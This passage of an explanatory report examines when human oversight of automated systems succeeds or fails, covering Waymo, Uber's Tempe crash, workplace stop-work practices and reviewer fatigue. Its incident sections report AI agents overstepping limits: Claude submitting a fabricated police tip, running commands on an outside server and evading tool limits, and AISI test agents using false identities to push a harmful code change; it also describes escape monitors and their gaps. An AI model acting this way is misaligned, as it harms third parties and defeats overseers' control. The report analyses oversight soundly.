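Other explanations are possible because the study was observational. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier one. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so something besides reliance on it may have lowered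 detection both with and without AI.

A better study would introduce the AI at different clinics at randomly chosen times, keep workloads similar, and follow each doctor's unassisted examinations for a year or more. If detection fell only at the clinics that had the AI, reliance on it would be the likely cause. Until such a study is done, a hospital that wants its doctors to catch what the AI misses could reasonably have them do some examinations without it and track how many adenomas they find.

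## Incidents in which human intervention failed or worked

Usage records rarely show what an overseer was looking at when they made a mistake, or whether anyone else could have stopped the system. Investigators have reconstructed a few incidents in enough detail to at least partly answer these questions.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

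The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave this account in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings do not cover what the assistant could see or how long the answer took, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The assistant could set the car moving with a one-word answer. There was little need to hurry, because the car was stationary and waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it only briefly. The car's own first response was correct, and the human intervention turned a safe outcome into a dangerous one.

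Other traffic may have misled the assistant on a seemingly easy question, though this is only a guess. Three cars had already passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed between the car's question and the assistant's answer. An assistant who saw them pass might have concluded that the bus's signals were off.

The question's wording also made mistakes harder to catch. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "no" could mean that the assistant saw some other vehicle or a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would have made a contradiction easier to notice.

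A wrong "no" is also much more serious than a wrong "yes", because it may put a child in danger rather than delay the car. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any "no" about a school bus. If each assistant wrongly answered "no" once in 50 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 times. In practice, both would be wrong more often than that, because they would be looking at the same unclear picture.

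### A school district that could only ask

The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles that illegally pass them when stopped. By December 2025, the district had counted at least 19 such violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

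The school district had good evidence and plenty of time, but no authority over Waymo's cars. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Koopman also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating in the conditions where they happen. The decision to stop would then follow a fixed rule instead of being left to the company, which loses money by stopping.

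Waymo chose to fix the software and told regulators that it had finished updating all affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. It filed a formal recall in December. The January incident happened afterwards, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The inquiry is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

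A software update may stop cars from setting off again on their own, but it won't necessarily help when a person tells them to go. NHTSA would need to separate these two kinds of violation to judge whether the fix worked. If many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from an assistant, Waymo would also have to change the questions its cars send to assistants, how it trains the assistants, or how much the cars rely on them.

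Remote assistants can be useful even when they cannot prevent an accident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road, causing minor injuries. The car had braked by itself, and there was no time to consult anyone. According to the NTSB, an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

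### The test driver in Tempe

The best-known failure of a human overseer in a self-driving car occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The steering wheel and brake pedal gave her all the physical control she needed.

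According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the system to then delay its response for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The driver got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had been looking down at her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

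A rough calculation gives an idea of how much time she would have needed. The distance a car travels before it stops is

*v × t + v² / 2b*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the driver's reaction time and *b* is the rate of braking. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 57 metres to stop, which it covered in 2.9 seconds at full speed. A driver who began to react three seconds before the impact could probably have stopped in time, while one who began a second before it could do almost nothing. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

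The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for not adequately assessing the risks of its tests, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed the company's failures to an inadequate safety culture.

Uber's cars had cameras pointed at the driver, and the recordings could have shown supervisors that drivers were using their phones, but supervisors rarely checked them. A few months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two employees per test car to one. The NTSB found that this made the poor supervision more harmful. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a driver looking at a phone.

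Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving, so it relied on one person, on a dull route at night, to catch whatever the software missed. Bainbridge's warning about watching a quiet display for half an hour applies directly here. The driver should not have been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But a company that expects drivers to lose concentration can check whether they are watching the road. After the crash, Uber began doing so in real time and put a second employee back in the car.

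The Austin assistant and the Tempe driver both missed something important, but they needed different kinds of help. The car had directed the assistant's attention to the bus, so better pictures, a clearer question or a second opinion might have prevented the mistake. These would not have helped the Tempe driver, who wasn't looking.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was taking part in an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages had a form for tips. The model submitted a message saying that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

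Nobody was in a position to stop the model when it submitted the form. Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything that could cause damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. If the test didn't require real submissions, Anthropic could have followed IMDA's advice and blocked them all in the software around the model instead of relying on instructions.

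The tip did little damage. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who later found it in the website's records, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The limited damage was partly luck, because a more convincing tip might have reached a detective and wasted time on a real case.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. Police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". About nine-tenths of the delay passed before Anthropic discovered the submission. A rule requiring companies to report incidents on the day they discover them would have shortened the delay by just over a week, while a check that detected the form being submitted could have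 shortened it by more than two months.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the affected websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

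*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that Anthropic had already added after earlier security incidents. The check looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This design is sensible because it doesn't rely on the person to act before the harm happens. But it may not catch a model that has permission to use the internet and fills in an ordinary form, because that access is expected.

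After discovering the tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and started moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. This result is less reassuring about new cases than about the disclosed ones, because Anthropic knew what the tools had to catch.

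Cutting off internet access is the most dependable of these changes because it works even when nobody is watching. It also makes some tests less realistic, so Anthropic will have a reason to restore access, and the monitoring will matter more once it does.

The public has to rely on Anthropic's account of most of these cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. The Philadelphia police could confirm the tip from their own records, but they hadn't known to look for it until Anthropic told them.

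### The maintainer who refused

Ten days after the false tip, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its own tests had also acted on the live internet. A person outside the organisation stopped the most serious attempt.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public open-source software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, recognised the problem and rejected it.

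The maintainer was well placed to intervene. The proposed code was available to read, and the project could not adopt it without approval. The maintainer had no fixed deadline and needed nobody else's permission to reject the change. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the maintainer had causal power, access to the facts, fitting intentions and enough self-control, although self-control was presumably harder under pressure from what looked like several other people.

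This is prior approval at its best. If the maintainer had been busy and ignored the request, the code would still have stayed out.

At AISI, as at Anthropic, the main delay was in noticing that anything was wrong. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and the alert that exposed it came from general security monitoring of data leaving the institute's systems. Nobody was using a tool designed to monitor the agents as they worked. After the alert, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

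AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer had never agreed to act as a safeguard for a British government test. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and one who was tired or trusted the false identities might have approved the change. AISI is now adding tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It will also check that its test tasks can be solved as intended, since some agents had wrongly concluded that they had to go outside the test to succeed.

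### California's freeway ban

Regulators can intervene in a whole fleet at once. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

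The highway patrol officers at the scene could see the danger and had the legal authority to stop traffic. A human driver would normally understand why police cars were blocking the road, but at least one Waymo car did not respond as the officers needed. They had no way to enforce their authority on the car, so the state had to deal with the company.

California was in a much stronger position than the Austin school district because it could restrict where the cars operated without Waymo's agreement. It also didn't need to diagnose the software fault first. This makes a temporary restriction useful, provided the regulator says what the company must demonstrate to have it lifted.

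The ban, imposed after the incidents, may make some freeway passengers less safe if they switch to cars driven by people. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that average doesn't show whether the cars are safe around a freeway closure, where a mistake at high speed could kill a road worker. Restricting only freeway driving was a reasonable compromise because it left the company's city service running.

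### What is known about the Minab strike

There is much less evidence about human intervention in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help process targets.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

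These reports do not establish what the people who reviewed the target saw, how long they had or whether any of them could have stopped the strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, someone noticed a problem but could not get others to act on it. That would be a failure of authority or escalation, which slower reviews alone would not have fixed.

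### Perception, authority, time and reporting

The better-documented cases failed at different points:

| Person or body | What they could see | What they could do | Time to act | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant, Austin | Not published | Tell the car whether the bus's signals were active | The car could wait | The answer, and a car that relied on it |
| School district, Austin | Film of repeated violations | Ask Waymo to stop | Months | Authority |
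| Test driver, Tempe | The road, if she looked | Brake and steer | A few seconds | Attention, and Uber's supervision |
| Anthropic's staff | Records of the test, afterwards | Restrict the test beforehand | None once it submitted the form | Detection, then reporting |
| Open-source maintainer | The proposed code | Refuse it | No fixed deadline | Nothing at this step |
| Officers on the freeway | The closure and the cars | Block the road | Probably seconds | The car's response to them |

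Extra time would have helped the Tempe driver only if she had used it to look at the road. It would not have helped the school district, which already had months. Giving authority to the district might have prevented the January incident even if someone had answered the car's query incorrectly. An organisation that responds to every incident by retraining the person closest to it will therefore miss many remedies.

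Reporting failures, by contrast, do most of their damage later. Faster reporting could not have prevented the false tip, which was already in the police website's records when Anthropic's delay began. But for 72 days Anthropic did not know that its instructions had a gap, and it could have run the same kind of test again. Slow detection also gives the people affected less chance to protect themselves. If the tip had reached a detective, the police would have needed to know within days that it was false.

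In three of the cases, the person who might have intervened depended on someone else's earlier decision. Uber left one driver alone in the car, Waymo let a single answer set a car moving, and Anthropic ran a test in which a model could submit real forms. These decisions were easier to change than human attention, and the people who made them had far more time to think than the person who might have intervened.

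### Interventions that leave no trace

Investigators mostly choose cases because something went wrong, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often human intervention works. When an assistant correctly tells a car that a school bus has its signals on, the car waits and nobody opens an inquiry. The NTSB's account of the January incident is consistent with assistants getting this wrong once in ten times or once in 10,000.

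The maintainer's refusal became widely known only because AISI was investigating its own test. Maintainers reject bad code all the time, and most of those decisions go unnoticed outside the project. The same must be true of nurses who question a dose and clerks who hold a payment. Some bad interventions also go unnoticed, such as when an assistant wrongly tells a car to wait and only makes a passenger late.

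In AISI's investigation, staff reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them, or about 8%. Few investigations allow such a rate to be calculated. However, it applies to agents under unusual conditions and doesn't measure how often people catch misbehaviour. One refusal by one maintainer is far too little evidence to estimate that.

Waymo and the Austin school district might be able to measure how often assistants answer correctly when a car requests help with a school bus. Waymo presumably records each request and answer, and the district's buses have cameras and known routes. By comparing their records for a school year, the two could count the right answers as well as the wrong ones, and check how often the car would have been right without help.

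## How workplaces make stopping and overriding routine

Car factories, airlines and oil rigs had to persuade junior staff to interrupt expensive work long before anyone asked clerks to overrule AI agents. Their practices differ in who may intervene, what happens in the first few minutes afterwards, who investigates, and how the organisation treats the person who intervened.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

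On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a defect or falls behind can call for help by pulling a cord or pressing a button. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), a team leader then comes over while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if the team leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the vehicle reaches a fixed position. The Systems Thinker (2010) puts the time available at about a minute. After that the problem escalates, and the plant manager may eventually come to the spot.

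This arrangement needs people who are free to help. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), an account of a visit to a plant in Japan, reports that there was one team leader for every eight workers and that help came within seconds. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. According to The Systems Thinker, each call also lets the team trace the problem to its root cause by repeatedly asking why it happened.

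Separating the call from the stop makes it worth acting on a weak suspicion. A call pays when

*p × L > h + s × C*

where *p* is the chance that the defect is real, *L* is the loss from letting it through, *h* is the cost of the team leader's visit, *s* is the share of calls that end in a stop, and *C* is the cost of a stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed defect costs $2,000, a visit $5 and a stop $5,000, and that one call in 50 ends in a stop. The average call then costs $105, so a worker should call whenever the chance of a real defect is above about 5%. If every pull stopped the line, pulling the cord wouldn't pay even for a certain defect.

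The formula includes only the company's costs. A worker may also expect stopping the line to irritate the supervisor, and gains little personally from catching a bad part. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that a worker's reputation for pulling the cord depends on how the supervisor responds in the first ten seconds, which Toyota's booklet leaves out.

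The best-known figures come from a BBC story quoted by Lean Blog (2007), which gave about 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at Ford's new truck factory in Dearborn, Michigan. The Toyota figure is uncertain, because Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the plant's virtual tour as giving 5,000 pulls a day, or about 25,000 in a five-day week. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different things, but both are far higher than Ford's.

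Ford's River Rouge plant already had stop ropes and signal boards in 1931, according to *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford’s River Rouge Plant in 1931* (Baudin, 2013), so a lack of equipment does not explain Ford's problem. At Dearborn, Ford had also created a team leader role and worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from one news story comparing two plants.

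Toyota had to overcome the same fear. Fujio Cho, who ran the Kentucky plant in its early years, was most surprised that its workers were afraid to pull the cord, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

A factory in Fremont, California, provides better evidence that management can change such habits. General Motors closed it in 1982, and it reopened two years later as a joint venture that Toyota managed. Most of the workers came from the old plant. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), Paul Adler reported that productivity was soon more than twice the old plant's, and that absenteeism fell from at least 20% to 3 or 4%. Toyota changed the training, job security and much else at the same time, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the cord. The returning workers had also lost their jobs once, which gave them a strong reason to make the new plant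 succeed.

Toyota treats too few pulls of the andon cord, which workers use to flag problems, as a reason to investigate. Gemba Academy cites Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, as saying that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. Similarly, when a person reviewing an AI system's decisions rarely overrides them, the system may be working well or the reviewer may be missing its errors.

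### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found this ambiguity in hospitals. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors in eight units, expecting the better teams to make fewer. Recorded error rates varied about tenfold between units and were higher in those with better leadership and working relationships. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where the rates were high. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably detecting and reporting more errors, not making more.

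Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the idea led to a larger study. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. Teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback more, discussed errors more, and performed better. The study can't rule out that success made teams feel safe.

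An organisation that starts to welcome overrides should expect their number to rise at first. A manager who takes the rise as proof that the AI or the staff have got worse may punish staff for the overrides the organisation wanted to encourage.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

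The FAA responded by funding a national reporting system, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a mistake or a hazard. The reports go to NASA because people are reluctant to confess to the regulator that can punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details before removing the names, and they send out alerts about hazards. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

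The system is an example of just culture, a policy under which organisations punish recklessness but not honest errors or reports. It depends on people believing that they won't be punished for either of these. In 2001, a new Danish law made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

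Most of these problems must previously have gone unreported, because Danish controllers almost certainly didn't become 60 times more error-prone. But the rise in reports doesn't show how many accidents the law prevented. Fatal airline accidents are too rare in a small country for anyone to measure a change, and aircraft, radar and training were improving at the same time.

### Teaching juniors to challenge captains

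A crew member who challenges the captain during a flight can save the current crew, whereas a report helps later ones. In 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but did not press the point. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

United Airlines began what became known as crew resource management training in 1981. The training teaches junior crew members to state a concern, repeat it more directly and propose an action, and it teaches captains to invite challenges. Many airlines have a rule that if the pilot flying ignores two challenges, the other pilot takes control. Crews practise this in a simulator and discuss it with an instructor afterwards.

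In 1994, the NTSB reviewed 37 major American accidents involving crew errors and found that in 31 of them a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of crew resource management training and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour, but had too little evidence to determine whether the training reduced accidents.

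Some of the best evidence of an effect on deaths comes from surgery. In a 2010 study of 108 American veterans' hospitals, Neily and colleagues found that surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that introduced similar team training and by 7% in the 34 that did not. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, but the comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study.

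Training hasn't made speaking up automatic. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who said they had stayed silent in about half the situations where they thought they should speak up. Pilots also rarely stop themselves. Airlines set limits on speed and rate of descent for a safe landing, and many promise not to blame a pilot who abandons a landing. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandoned only about 3% of approaches that were outside the limits. Clear limits and a promise of no blame are evidently not enough when continuing nearly always ends safely.

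### Stop-work authority offshore

A 2013 US rule gives everyone on offshore oil and gas facilities stop-work authority, which lets them halt work when they see an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely. Work resumes when the person with final authority on the facility decides the danger has passed. Companies must train workers in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

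The rule followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, in which an oil rig exploded and 11 workers died. The rig's owner, Transocean, already had a stop-work policy. Yet in a crew survey it commissioned a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of respondents felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The survey shows that workers can have a written right to stop work while many doubt that they can safely use it. It doesn't prove that fear kept anyone silent on the night of the explosion, when several people also misread the warning signs.

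Workers also stay silent for reasons besides fear of their employer. In 2010, the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 workers in hazardous industries, including oil and gas. The workers said they intervened in only about 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. They often stayed silent because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry, or thought speaking up would make no difference. The consultancy sells training in how to speak up, so it had an interest in finding a problem, but its results are similar to the airline survey's.

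The rule has no equivalent of Toyota's team leader, the one person who comes to look when a worker on the line calls for help. A worker who stops a drilling operation may halt dozens of colleagues at once, and must be confident enough to do it before anyone has confirmed the danger.

### High-reliability organisations

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers might later criticise the decision, but they would not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praised one who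 was right.

In a frequently retold example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's command sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day. Everyone on deck could see that the seaman was commended for admitting a mistake, even though doing so had caused an expensive interruption.

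Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified general habits from this research, including paying constant attention to small failures and letting the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. These descriptions are useful, but the researchers chose organisations because they were reliable. Without comparing them to similar organisations that had more accidents, it is hard to know which habits mattered. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) also documented many near-misses with American nuclear weapons, whose safety record had looked excellent from outside.

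### What overseers want from the job

There is little research of this kind on AI oversight, but in one small study, Faas and colleagues used grading workshops to examine how the work feels. Most of the 12 participants began by rechecking every answer. One attributed this to the layout, which looked like the exams they used to mark.

Some participants felt bored or useless, but their experience depended partly on what they were looking for. One looked for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another tried to stop the AI from wrongly failing anyone and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group.

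Besides clearer responsibilities, the participants wanted to understand how the AI worked, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other people. Two of the four groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual answers, to discourage people from regrading everything. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Another proposed a shared board for strange or funny answers, which would give reviewers a reason to look for unusual cases and talk about them.

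Faas and colleagues link these wishes to an established theory of good work, under which jobs should offer stimulating tasks, mastery, autonomy, social contact and tolerable demands. They also note that these aims can conflict. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, which could make the work more pleasant but increase bias. The exercise lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show what the job is like after a year.

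### Managing agents at Anthropic

Some workplaces already treat checking AI as a large part of the job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of employees' agent sessions devoted to "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that the rise took six months.

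The 22% figure for meta-work comes from a program that classified a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Meta-work included oversight, such as reviewing other agents' work and monitoring groups of agents, but also writing instructions for agents and documenting working methods, so an employee could do a lot of it without ever stopping an agent.

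Nobody at Anthropic could read everything the agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long it would take to read one week's output:

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do.

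The agents don't help much with that decision. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they report serious problems. Toyota's cord doesn't indicate urgency either, but the team leader can walk over and see the problem within seconds.

The study also found that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Neely objects that if the clock is left running, the hours after someone has gone home for the night count as waiting, and Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Toyota pays team leaders to be available so that the line rarely waits. A company that regards a waiting agent as waste may instead press its reviewers to hurry.

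According to PyTorchKR, the study found no difference in how often programmers deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code from the same person, month and folder. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but it covers only flaws that somebody found, so it is weak evidence about rare or hidden ones.

A bigger worry is whether there will be enough experienced reviewers in the future. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Hochstein asks where senior engineers will come from if companies stop hiring junior ones. In an earlier internal Anthropic study, one employee noticed that junior colleagues were asking questions less often. If colleagues consult each other less, it may be harder to use aviation's methods for challenging a mistake, which rely on a second person being there.

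Checking also takes up time at other companies. SoftwareSeni's *The Botsitter Economy* describes a survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI, in which "botsitting" took up 6.4 hours, or 37% of the time workers spent with AI. The figure is only a rough indication because it comes from a vendor and is reported second-hand. It also doesn't show whether managers thank or blame employees who reject an AI's work.

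### How oversight can wear out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve an agent's work instead of doing it get less practice and lose track of the details, so their judgment gets worse and they approve more quickly. If a developer then trains the agent using those approvals as signs of success, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next review even less careful.

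The first half of this argument extends Bainbridge's and has some support, including the fall in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopists, though that fall had other possible causes. But much of the paper's evidence concerns people who use AI to write or learn, and their habits may differ from those of people assigned to oversee it. The second half, in which agents learn from tired reviewers, is a reasonable warning, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened.

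The evidence for the paper's remedies is uneven, and it is strongest for returning work to people from time to time. In a 1996 experiment that the paper cites, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. The participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Those who then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards than those who had not. The experiment covered three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how often someone would need to run the task by hand over a year.

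| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Rotate between automated and manual work | The 1996 experiment found better monitoring after ten minutes of manual work |
| Enforce breaks | In Norman Mackworth's 1948 studies of watchkeeping, half-hour rests prevented the usual decline in attention |
| Practise regularly without AI | Plausible from research on skill loss, but the paper reports no trial with overseers of agents |
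| Train people to notice their own fatigue | The paper reports no trial showing that it helps them catch more errors |
| Plant known errors | Useful for measuring the catch rate; the effect on everyday attention is less certain |
| Keep the reviewer separate from whoever benefits from approval | Follows from what is known about incentives, but the paper does not test it |

Fatigue training depends on tired people realising that they are tired, so it seems a poor choice as the only safeguard. Breaks, rotation and planted errors avoid this problem.

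Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly reviewers approve requests and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it in performance reviews. A just culture would limit that risk. For example, a reviewer who misses several planted errors could get a break or more training without a mark on their record.

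### Which practices suit AI oversight

An assembly worker can often see or feel that a door doesn't fit, but a reviewer looking at a single biased score or a plausible but wrong diagnosis may see no sign of the error. The cord and stop-work authority can therefore help only with errors that people can recognise.

Pilots also risk their own lives, while a recruiter does not suffer when a program wrongly rejects an applicant. This difference matters, but its effect is limited, since pilots still continue nearly all approaches that are outside their airline's limits. The example of the grader who worried about failing students suggests that showing reviewers whom an error would hurt could partly substitute for personal risk.

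Of these practices, Toyota's way of separating the call for help from the stop seems the easiest to transfer. The wholesaler in the earlier example holds its payments until a batch goes out at six o'clock. A clerk who doubted a payment could press a button that calls a senior colleague but doesn't yet cancel the payment. If they hadn't resolved the doubt by six, the payment would drop out of the batch. The clerk would need only a suspicion, and a false alarm would take up a few minutes of the colleague's time. This wouldn't work for an action that takes effect at once, such as a command that deletes files without a backup.

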